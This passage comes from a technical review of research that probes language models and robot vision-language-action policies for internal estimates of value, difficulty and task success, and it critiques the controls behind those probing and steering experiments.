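To test whether the model uses these coordinates, the researchers set them to zero, one layer at a time, while the model solved problems from MATH500, a set of 500 math questions. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, whose layers each have 3,584 coordinates, so the top 1% is about 36. For comparison, they zeroed random coordinates, coordinates that a similar probe used to predict the next token, and coordinates chosen by Wanda, a method that takes the size of activations into account to find parts of a network that can be removed with little harm. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of the problems.

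| Layer changed | Value coordinates | Random | Next-token coordinates | Top coordinates by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Setting the value coordinates to zero reduced accuracy to between 1.2% and 37.0%, while setting random coordinates to zero left it at 74.6% on average. These few value coordinates are clearly important to the model, but it is much less clear whether that is because they encode value.

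The researchers call the evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Later layers may depend heavily on such high-activation coordinates for reasons unrelated to reward, so setting them to zero could disrupt almost any computation.

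Some of the controls address this concern. In layer 2, zeroing coordinates with "massive activations" left accuracy at 76.0%, and zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between activation vectors, lowered it to 65.8%. The next-token probe also selected almost entirely different coordinates, which might not have happened if the selection procedure simply favoured those with the largest activations. But the researchers tested large activations only in layer 2, and the damage was worst in layers 3 and 5. Activation size may explain more of the damage in layer 3, where the Wanda selection cut accuracy to 48.2%.

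They also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Zeroing the layer 2 coordinates reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8%, but accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%. The model therefore had not broken down completely. However, the difference could come from the length of the answers. A math solution can take hundreds of tokens, while a factual answer takes only a few words, so a small disturbance at every token has many more chances to cause a mistake in the math solution.

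Even without these confounds, a fall in accuracy would not meet the standard for saying that a model uses its value estimate. Zero represents neither a low nor a high estimate, and a model that solves 1.2% of problems is not behaving as a model with a low estimate would. A more specific test would moderately raise or lower the encoded chance of success. If the model uses the estimate, lowering it should make the model abandon an approach or recheck its work more often, and raising it should make the model finish sooner.

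### Signals of unexpected progress

The same researchers looked for coordinates that track changes in the chance of success during an answer. They divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. They used the share of correct completions to estimate the value at that point. If the share rises from 0.4 to 0.9 over one paragraph, the prediction error is about +0.5. They trained a probe to predict these errors and again found that it needed only a small share of the coordinates. They call these coordinates "dopamine neurons", because dopamine cells in the brain respond to rewards that are better or worse than expected.

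In their examples, the activity of one coordinate in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall relationship was weaker than the examples suggest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across the layers, counting only paragraphs in which the chance of success changed by more than 0.3. Including smaller changes lowered the correlation.

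The signal was still useful for search. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next one, and a program kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% when the program picked at random. A program separate from the model acted on the prediction, as when OpenAI used its win predictor to choose characters.

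### Value coordinates in the base model

If RL created the value coordinates, the base model should not have them. The researchers therefore fitted value probes to the pretrained base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and to SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, two models that others had trained from it with RL. They measured the overlap between two sets of coordinates as the number of coordinates in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

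| Models compared | Overlap of top 10% | Overlap of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.429 | 0.283 |
| Base and PPO-Zero | 0.408 | 0.290 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 0.362 | 0.236 |
| Expected by chance | 0.053 | 0.005 |

With 36 coordinates in each set, an overlap of 0.283 means the two sets share about 16. By chance, they would usually share none or one.

According to the paper, the two RL-trained models in the third row both learned from automatically checked rewards, through different training pipelines. Apart from the name "PPO-Zero", the paper gives no indication of which algorithm produced either model, so it does not support treating the row as a comparison between training with and without a critic. Each RL-trained model overlaps more with the base model than with the other, so both probably inherited most of the shared coordinates from pretraining, whatever algorithm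 came afterwards.

The concern about large activations applies here too. A fine-tuned model inherits the coordinates with unusually large activations from its base model, so a probe that favoured those coordinates would find an overlap whether or not they encoded value. Repeating the comparison with the next-token coordinates would show how much overlap the selection procedure produces for a quantity unrelated to reward.

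### Difficulty probes during GRPO

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 8,890 math problems and saved a copy after each of the 67 steps. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. For every copy, they fitted new linear probes to predict a question's difficulty from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer.

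The difficulty labels for problems from the AMC, an American school math competition, reflect how well students did, while those for GSM8K reflect how well a collection of other language models did. Both sets come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

During training, the probes for human difficulty stayed level or improved, especially in the middle layers. The probes for model difficulty weakened in the early and middle layers, by up to half in places. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that GRPO strengthens the human-difficulty signal and overwrites the model-difficulty signal, which they regard as noisy.

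They also removed the linear trend over training from both the probe scores and the model's accuracy, and compared what was left. Copies with better human-difficulty probes tended to be more accurate, while copies with better model-difficulty probes tended to be less accurate. But all the copies came from a single training run, and each differs only slightly from the one before. As with the drifting neurons in the striatum debate, the correlations could therefore be due to chance, even with the linear trend removed.

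In a separate experiment on the same model before GRPO, Lugoloobi and Russell added the human-difficulty direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered. Moving the activations towards "easy" made the answers shorter and more accurate, with more Python code, while moving them towards "hard" made the answers longer and mostly less accurate. A model that used an estimate of difficulty to decide how much to write might behave this way. However, the unmodified model sometimes repeated one word until it ran out of space, so the improvement could come from anything that interrupts such loops. They report no comparison with random directions.

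### Whether the labels went stale

The model-difficulty probes could have weakened without any erosion of a value estimate, because their labels record the success of other models and stayed fixed while this one improved. Suppose other models found questions A, B and C progressively harder, and this model's own chances of success were initially 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If training raises them to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, C becomes easier for it than B. A perfect internal estimate of its own chances would then have a rank correlation of only 0.5 with the old labels, down from 1.

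The activations must still have changed, since Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a new probe to each copy, and that probe could have used any feature of the question. But if the old probes had worked mainly by detecting the model's estimate of its own chances, they would weaken as soon as those chances stopped resembling other models' results. The two sets of labels also cover different problems, so the contrast between them could be due to the difference between competition problems and school exercises.

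Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed both difficulties. They used about 4,000 AMC problems for both labels and measured each model's success rate on them, with 50 attempts per problem for the Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. As an input control, they also fitted a linear model to each problem's word frequencies. The table gives rank correlations.

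| Model | Human difficulty, activations | Human difficulty, words | Own success, activations | Own success, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

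Activations predicted success better than the words did in every row, so the models have done some processing that makes their success easier to predict. For GPT-OSS-20B, the own-success probe also predicted failures better than the actual human difficulty ratings did at every level of effort, so it picks up more than how hard people find the problems.

The last three rows also show that a probe's score can fall without any erosion. GPT-OSS-20B has the same weights at all three levels of effort, but the correlation for its own success drops from 0.58 to 0.40. The word control drops by about as much, from 0.42 to 0.25, which suggests that success itself became harder to predict. With more effort the model solves most of the problems, and five attempts barely distinguish the remaining ones. A problem with a true success rate of 0.90 is solved on all five attempts 59% of the time, and one with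 a rate of 0.95, 77% of the time.

A model that improves during GRPO would produce the same effect. To show that training had eroded an estimate, researchers would need to measure success rates again at every checkpoint and find that the activations no longer predicted them better than the text did. POISE comes closest to such a test, because Choi and colleagues compared its probe with newly sampled answers during training. They found no decline, but the probe also had access to an answer, and they did not compare it with predictions from the text.

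### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining could produce an estimate of success without any reward. In the training text, hard problems tend to have long solutions, and a calculation that has gone wrong is often followed by a correction or an impossible result. A model that recognizes hard problems and mistaken calculations will therefore predict the next words better. This would also explain why how hard a problem is for people is easier to decode than the model's own success, since the text contains much evidence about what people find hard but none about what this particular model will be able to do.

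The probes that Lugoloobi and Russell fitted to 60 models support this explanation for math. The table compares several pretrained models with their released instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Math, human labels | Math, labels from other models | Coding, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 → 0.864 | 0.489 → 0.549 | 0.624 → 0.757 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.868 → 0.874 | 0.526 → 0.580 | 0.649 → 0.811 |
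| Qwen3-4B | 0.868 → 0.871 | 0.540 → 0.516 | 0.585 → 0.695 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.857 → 0.857 | 0.516 → 0.513 | 0.578 → 0.692 |

The later training barely improved the human-difficulty probes' scores for math, but raised them by between 0.11 and 0.16 for coding. Training could have caused the coding increase, but not necessarily through RL, since the later training also includes learning from written examples. The method may also bias the comparison toward the later versions, because the probes use the tokens that mark the end of a user's message in a chat. A model that has not learned from chats may not encode information about the question at those tokens.

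DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had no RL training. It learned to reason by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with RL. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the probe's predictions for the distilled model had correlations of 0.784 and 0.814 with its success on the two math datasets. A probe can therefore predict a model's success even if the model was never rewarded for its own answers, although this one imitated solutions from a model that was.

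*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compared six reasoning models with similar instruction-tuned models. Five of the reasoning models were trained by imitation, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, was also trained with RL. Linear probes on the last prompt token predicted the difficulty of programming problems about equally well in both groups. Probes applied while the models were writing did worse on the reasoning models. At least for code, reasoning training did not make difficulty easier to decode, but one model with RL is little evidence about the effect of RL in particular.

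Gjølbye and colleagues also measured how direct a path the activations followed from token to token, dividing the distance between the path's ends by its total length. Longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons, so they corrected for answer length. After this correction, the reasoning models followed more direct paths on harder programming problems (a median correlation of 0.41 between directness and difficulty), while the other models showed almost no relationship (−0.04). When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that the difficulty probe had found, the paths did not change in proportion to the push. The difficulty signal that a linear probe detects apparently does not cause the more direct paths.

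## Robot policies trained only by imitation

Language models can acquire an estimate of success in pretraining, but most of those in the GRPO experiments also went through RL. Many robot policies are instead trained only by imitation. A demonstrator performs a task, and training adjusts the network to output the same actions when given the same camera images. The loss measures how much the network's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and training uses no reward or critic. If expected return can be decoded from such a policy, training on reward cannot be the reason.

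Most of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually start from a model pretrained on images and text. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to several VLAs, including the open model OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's Pi0.5.

### Predicting success from single frames

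The data came from LIBERO-Goal, one of the simulated task sets in *LIBERO* (2023). Its ten tasks have the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in the goal, such as opening a drawer or putting a wine bottle on a rack. Zhang and colleagues used 1,400 runs, some successful and some failed, totaling 311,719 frames.

They labelled each frame with discounted success. In a successful run of T steps, the frame at step t has the label

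vₜ = 0.99ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵗ

and every frame of a failed run has the label 0. In a successful run of 150 steps, the label is 0.22 at the first frame, 0.61 fifty steps before the last and 1 at the last. This is the return when the only reward is 1 for completing the task. The same runs supply the labels for every model, so the labels can't reflect the value of each model's own policy. Zhang and colleagues call the signal "value-like" and do not claim to have found a true value function.

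Their probe was a ridge regression, a linear probe that penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. They tested it separately on new runs of the tasks used to fit it and on tasks left out of the fitting. The table gives R² for the best layer of each model.

| Input to the probe | New runs, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image encoder) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
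| CLIP (image encoder) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own position sensors | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the run elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Identity of the task | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### How much of the signal is in the picture

A random projection, which multiplies its input by random weights and involves no learning, reaches three-quarters of Pi0.5's score. The two general image encoders, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and CLIP (trained on images with captions), close most of the remaining gap, though neither learned to control a robot. Pi0.5 scores only 0.05 higher than DINOv2, and OpenVLA 0.07 higher. These margins may slightly overstate the policies' advantage, because Zhang and colleagues could choose the best of several layers for each policy but list only one set of features for each image encoder.

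Much of the signal therefore comes from the image, and the policy adds a modest amount. An image of the gripper already holding the bottle above the rack predicts success whichever network processes it. Pi0.5's best score came from its vision encoder, which doesn't receive the instruction.

The low score for elapsed time is less reassuring than it looks, because elapsed time was bound to predict the labels poorly. Suppose half the frames come from successful runs of 120 steps and half from failed runs. The fraction of the run elapsed could then account for at most about 10% of the variation in the labels, while knowing only whether the run succeeds would account for 81%. The R² figures mostly measure how well a probe can tell frames of successful runs from frames of failed ones, and Zhang and colleagues note that the two kinds of run differ in coarse visual appearance.

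Pi0, the predecessor of Pi0.5, scores below a random projection even though it receives the camera images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its features are so specialized for generating actions that they have lost the information about outcomes. But Pi0.5 generates actions in a similar way, and an earlier study, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), found that progress through a task was about as decodable from Pi0 as from Pi0.5 after both had trained on the same tasks. Pi0's low score may instead be due to a technical problem, such as a mismatch between the model and the data.

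The probes also depended heavily on familiar scenes. On another benchmark, RobotWin, a probe on Pi0.5's vision encoder had an R² of 0.87 for familiar tasks and −0.85 for unfamiliar ones, the latter much worse than always predicting the average. The drop was smaller on LIBERO-Goal, possibly because its unfamiliar tasks share a scene with the familiar ones.

### Pairs from the same task and moment

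Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and timestep whose labels differed by at least 0.20, so that a probe could not succeed just by identifying the task or timestep. A probe is right about a pair if it gives the higher score to the frame with the higher label.

Suppose three runs of one task have each reached step 60. The first will succeed after 100 steps in total, the second will succeed after 140, and the third will fail. Their labels are 0.68, 0.45 and 0, so any two make a valid pair. A probe that only counted steps, or only recognized the task, would give all three the same score and, with half credit for ties, would be right 50% of the time.

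The main Pi0.5 probe ordered 94% of 4,605 pairs correctly. Across ten versions of the probe, covering two choices of layer with five random seeds each, accuracy averaged 92% and was never below 90%. These results rule out the step-counting explanation that complicated the striatum studies. They also rule out the explanation that the probe merely recognized tasks with high success rates.

The paired test doesn't rule out the visual explanation. At step 60, one robot may be holding the bottle while another has knocked it over, and the difference is visible in the image. Zhang and colleagues report the test only for Pi0.5, so nobody knows whether DINOv2 or the random projection would also have reached 90%. Their negative control doesn't help because it randomly swaps which frame of each pair counts as the better one, and any probe would score about 50% on that.

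### Choosing among sampled actions

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to choose actions. Pi0.5 outputs actions in short sequences called chunks, and it can produce different chunks from the same observation. At each decision, their program did the following:

1. Sample 16 chunks from Pi0.5 and keep the first five actions of each.
2. Try each candidate in the simulator, restoring the starting state every time, and record whether the task succeeded, how much reward the simulator gave and how the probe scored the resulting observation.
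3. If any candidates completed the task, choose the one among them with the highest probe score. Otherwise, add the normalized reward to the normalized probe score and choose the candidate with the highest sum.

They compared this with the policy's default behaviour and with a random choice among 16 samples.

| Task | Episodes per method | Default | Random choice | Probe and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
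| Push the plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the wine on the rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, the selector produced 53 more successes than the default policy. Random choice, which doesn't use the probe, produced 21 of these. The probe could account for at most the other 32, and the simulator also contributed to those.

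The simulator's check for success helps the program a great deal. If each candidate has a 10% chance of completing the task within its five actions, a random choice succeeds 10% of the time, but at least one of 16 candidates succeeds 81% of the time, and the program always picks a successful candidate when there is one. The reward may have mattered less. LIBERO tasks normally give reward only on completion, and if that was the reward here, all the candidates would have had the same reward until one succeeded. The earlier choices would then have depended only on the probe's scores. Running the same program with random numbers in place of those scores would show how much the probe contributed, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

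Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *V-VLAPS* with another VLA, Octo. They trained a small network to predict discounted success from Octo's frozen features, then ran the same simulator search with and without its predictions. Over five sets of tasks, Octo alone succeeded 60.2% of the time. Both versions of the search reached 87.4% with ten minutes per episode. With thirty minutes, the search reached 88.4% without the value predictions and 91.6% with them, a difference of 16 successes in 500 episodes. Almost all the improvement over Octo alone therefore came from the simulator search. When the search stalled at the start of a hard task, the predicted values all lay between −0.01 and 0.02, so they could hardly rank the options. However, Zhang and colleagues' program looks only five actions ahead and may rely more on its probe than a deep search does.

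The low starting success rate on the plate task is also puzzling. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured a 98.0% success rate for Pi0.5 across LIBERO-Goal. If they ran each of the ten tasks equally often, the rate on every task must have been at least 80%, yet Zhang and colleagues report rates below 40% on three of them. Something in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, perhaps the model version or the 300-step limit, evidently hurt the policy's performance, and the selector may have partly compensated for that.

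In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a scorer to reproduce the selector's preferences, then used it alone, without the simulator, to choose among samples. On one drawer task, the scorer succeeded in 43 of 50 episodes, compared with 35 for random choice. On another, it succeeded in 23, compared with 25 for random choice. The first result is only partly due to the probe, because the simulator had influenced the choices the scorer learned from.

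### Progress probes on Pi0.5

A second study of Pi0.5 gives better evidence about what robot training adds. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the fraction of a run still to come, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at completion. All 300 runs they used, from six simulated tasks, were successful, so the target is the time left given that the robot succeeds and contains no information about the chance of success.

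On successful runs, the probe on Pi0.5 had an R² of 0.83. The same probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that Pi0.5 was built from, had an R² of 0.69. So most of the signal was present before the network learned any robot actions, and training on actions made it easier to decode. A probe on Robometer, an existing model trained specifically to judge progress in robot videos, reached 0.63, or 0.76 after further training on the same tasks.

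Unlike PaliGemma, Pi0.5 had already trained on 5,000 runs of tasks from this benchmark, which gave it an advantage. But in the earlier study, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that progress was about as decodable from the general version of Pi0.5, before that additional training. The improvement over PaliGemma therefore seems to come mostly from the broad robot training rather than from familiarity with these scenes.

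The October study also used the probe to detect failures. Its monitor raises an alarm when the decoded progress falls too far behind schedule:

score = predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

If successful runs average 100 steps, about 20% of the task should remain at step 80. If the probe predicts that half remains, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The highest score in each run separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.93 for Pi0.5 and 0.88 for PaliGemma. On a real robot arm, the monitor distinguished individual failed moments from normal ones with an AUC of 0.78.

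These figures overstate what the activations contribute, because the score also includes elapsed time. A probe that always output 0.5 would score 0.5 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 200. If failed runs continue to the time limit, as the study's definition of failure implies, their highest scores would exceed those of successful runs even if the probe used no information from the network. The comparison between Pi0.5 and PaliGemma is more useful, since both monitors include elapsed time in the same way.

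Other researchers have decoded failure itself from VLAs. *SAFE* (2025) reported that a policy's features moved into a "failure zone" when the robot failed, for example by dropping a pot. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, came closest to measuring the policy's own value. They ran OpenVLA on ten long tasks and estimated V at saved simulator states by running the policy several times from each one.

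They used these estimates to find the point after which a failing run could no longer recover. Before that point, a linear classifier on OpenVLA's activations distinguished eventual failures from successes with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.80 over whole runs. Much of the higher figure seems to come from recognizing runs that could no longer recover. The activations came from layer 0, close to the input, and the only baseline always predicted the more common outcome. OpenVLA succeeded on 80% of runs of one task and 12% of another, so a classifier could beat that baseline just by recognizing the task.

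### The instruction and the policy's actions

An estimate of the policy's expected return should depend on the instruction it was given. When a wine bottle is almost on the rack, a robot instructed to put it there is close to success, but a robot instructed to open a drawer has barely begun.

The probes mostly fail this test. In the August study, a probe that predicted progress with an R² of 0.95 gave nearly the same output when Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction. Training a probe on altered instructions, all labelled as no progress, made it respond to the change but lowered its R² to 0.33. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the instructions in LIBERO-Goal, their main probe gave the original instruction the higher score in 54% of cases. This rate varied widely by task and was 91% for the wine rack but 16% for the middle drawer.

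Pi0.5's actions in LIBERO-Goal depend heavily on the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, the success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. The policy must therefore be using information about the goal that the value probes mostly don't rely on, so the probes are unlikely to have found a quantity that the policy computes to choose its actions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this more directly by moving the encoded progress forward by a fifth of the task. If Pi0.5 used this signal to decide what to do next, its actions should have resembled those from later in the task. They did not, and probes on the following layers didn't detect the change. This is weak evidence that Pi0.5 doesn't use the signal, because the researchers edited only one direction in the first layer, by one fixed amount, and later layers could still compute the true stage of the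 task from the rest of the activations.

A policy may encode information that has little influence on what it does. In another set of LIBERO tasks, where each scene is normally paired with one target object, Jiang and colleagues instructed Pi0.5 to pick up a different object in the same scene. Linear probes accurately recovered the new target from the activations, but the robot went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%.

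### How imitation can produce value information

A policy can learn to track progress because it has to copy the right action at the right time. If the demonstrator closes the gripper on reaching a bottle and opens it once the bottle is on the rack, the network must distinguish these stages. Since demonstrations generally end in success, the stage also indicates how much time is left. The loss contains no reward, but the demonstrators were trying to complete the task, so their choices reflect which situations are worth reaching.

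A policy trained only on successful demonstrations has no examples of failure to learn from, so a probe's ability to detect failures needs a different explanation. A dropped bottle or a stalled arm produces images unlike those of a successful run, and a probe trained on both can learn the difference. The scores for DINOv2 and the random projection suggest that this visual difference explains much of what Zhang and colleagues decoded.

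Value-like information can therefore appear without reinforcement learning, so finding it in a policy trained by RL is not by itself evidence that training on reward put it there. For example, researchers decoded predictions of falling towers from OpenAI Five, but a network trained only to copy the agent's moves might have supported similar predictions.

An imitation-trained network could serve as a control for RL-trained policies in general. Researchers could record an RL agent's play and train a second network of the same design, from random weights, to imitate it. Once the copy played about as well, they could show both networks the same observations and fit the same kind of probe to each to predict the return. If return were clearly easier to decode from the original, the difference would have to come from how the two were trained. Repeating the comparison with an agent trained without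 a critic would show whether reward alone was enough to produce that difference.

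## Language model agents that act against the decoded value

Pi0.5 often reached for the wrong object even when a probe could recover the right one from its activations. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar mismatch in language models that act over many steps. They fitted probes for the value of each available action and found that the models often chose an action that the probes ranked below another. They call this value-policy dissociation and tried to reduce it by changing the models' activations.

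### A hidden grid and a simulated shop

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B without further training. In the first task, the agent must reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid within 24 steps. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists every free square and obstacle found so far. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 12.6% of its runs, Qwen2.5-32B in 58.1% and GPT-OSS-20B in 54.6%. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between two moves at some point in 81.2% of its runs.

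Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as

V(s,a) = −d(sₐ, g)

where sₐ is the square the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest path between them on the map so far, counting unseen squares as free. In one of their examples, the agent is at [1,1], the goal is at [1,4], and the agent has just discovered an obstacle at [1,2], directly in its way. Moving left or right leaves 4 steps and moving back leaves 6, so the values are −4, −4 and −6. This is not the policy's expected return, since an agent that usually loops may fail after any of these moves. It measures how good a move would be for an agent that then took the shortest path.

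The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The agent receives a request, such as one for a streaming media player under $340, and has 15 steps to search, click and buy. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the purchase matches the request. Here the value of clicking on a product is the average final reward over 40 continuations by the same model, which does estimate Q(s,a) for the model's own policy.

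The researchers sampled 48 actions at a time to find products to compare. They kept only situations where the samples included the model's most probable click and at least one other product. The WebShop results therefore cover only situations where the model gave appreciable probability to more than one product.

### The probes and what they were compared with

In the grid, a linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In WebShop, the researchers averaged the activations over each product's identifier in the list of clickable items. A linear classifier then used the difference between two products' averages to predict which product had the higher value. Both methods used only activations from before the model wrote anything.

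The comparison baselines ranked moves by Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus columns to the goal, ignoring obstacles. They ranked products by TF-IDF, which measures how many words a product shares with the request and gives more weight to rare words. Word overlap was already a strong predictor, and the WebShop probes ordered about 80% of pairs correctly.

The table shows how often the probe and the policy's most probable action were right, as a percentage of the situations tested.

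| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only policy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

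The imbalance between the two middle columns follows almost entirely from the probe being more accurate than the policy. For Qwen2.5-7B in the grid, the probe was right in 97.9% of states and the policy was wrong in 58.6%. If their errors were unrelated, the probe alone would be right in 57.4% of states, close to the actual 58.3%. The same calculation for this model in WebShop gives 43.2%, compared with an actual 43.9%. The table therefore shows that the activations support better decisions than the policy makes, but not that the policy had a correct ranking and overrode it.

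### Whether the model or the probe does the evaluating

The probe learned from many examples labeled with the correct values, while the model had only its instructions. A linear probe that ranks moves is in effect a small policy, trained to imitate the best moves from the model's activations. The probe may compute the ranking from facts in those activations without the model ever computing it.

The model's activations encoded the map's layout. Another linear probe labelled all 25 squares correctly as free, blocked or unseen in 72% to 80% of states, which is unsurprising because the prompt contains the map.

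A probe can also rank moves well using a weighted sum of simple facts. Suppose it scores each direction by how far the goal lies in that direction. On an empty grid, the highest-scoring move is always a best move. In the example above, left and right score 0 and moving back scores −3, which is the correct order. Manhattan distance is 4 after each of these moves, so it ranks them equally. A probe therefore needs only the agent's and the goal's coordinates to beat the Manhattan baseline there.

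Luo and colleagues addressed part of this problem. They trained a probe to predict the distance to the goal from every square, and it strongly outperformed Manhattan distance on squares where known obstacles force a detour. The probe must therefore use information about obstacles. Long detours also depend on combinations of obstacles, which a weighted sum of individual squares cannot fully capture, so the model may well have computed part of the distance itself.

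To interpret the probe's scores, researchers would need to fit the same probe to the coordinates and map written out as plain numbers, and to an untrained copy of the model. Luo and colleagues report neither control. Better scores in the middle layers do not replace these controls, because the last token of a chat prompt is normally the same marker every time, and its activations contain nothing about the map until attention layers copy that information in.

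The WebShop result is harder to explain as a calculation from a map, because the value depends on what the model would do after the click. But a product's price, category and place in the search results may all predict that value, and TF-IDF measures only shared words. TF-IDF is also a fixed formula, so unlike the probe, it can't learn from the labels which features matter. A fairer comparison would be a classifier trained on the text of the product listings, like the word-frequency control that Lugoloobi and colleagues used.

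### Directions that read value and directions that change choices

Steering a model along a probe's direction may fail even if the model uses the quantity the probe decodes. Suppose unit A contains the value plus some background signal, and unit B contains only the background. A probe can read the value exactly as A − B. When the value rises by 1, A rises by 1 and B stays the same. But the smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 raises A by 0.5 and lowers B by 0.5. If a later layer uses A + B, the real change raises that layer's input by 1, while the edit leaves it unchanged.

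The probe's weights are sometimes called a filter, and the direction in which the activations move is called a pattern. The two can differ greatly in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B.

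In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between the best filter and the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. They compared the directions at equal side effects on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was.

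The way researchers fit a probe matters as well. The weight that a linear probe gives to each principal direction of the activations is

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny chance correlation. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another's, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. The error was 13.7 with an unpenalized probe, the same as with no edit, and 7.1 with a well-chosen penalty. The unpenalized probe nevertheless fitted the birth years better.

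### Natural Value Transport

Luo and colleagues therefore learned a pattern for value, in a method they call Natural Value Transport (NVT). An ordinary probe predicts value from activations, but NVT predicts how activations change when value changes. It finds the matrix B that minimizes

Σ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where Δvᵢ is a difference in value, Δhᵢ is the matching difference in activations and wᵢ is the weight of the example. To shift the values by δv, the researchers add α · B · δv to the activations, where α sets the strength.

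In the grid, each training example was a pair of prompts that differed only in one square, which was free in the first and blocked in the second. The researchers measured the change in value with the probe and subtracted the average over the four moves, so the edits change how the moves compare but not the overall prospects. In WebShop, each example was a pair of products on the same page.

They then measured how much each unit of α increased the log-probability of the action the probe favoured, relative to the alternative. They compared NVT with four other edits:

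- the probe's direction, scaled to produce the desired change in the probe's output
- the probe's direction, at the same size as the NVT edit
- a shuffled version of NVT, at the same size
- a random direction, at the same size

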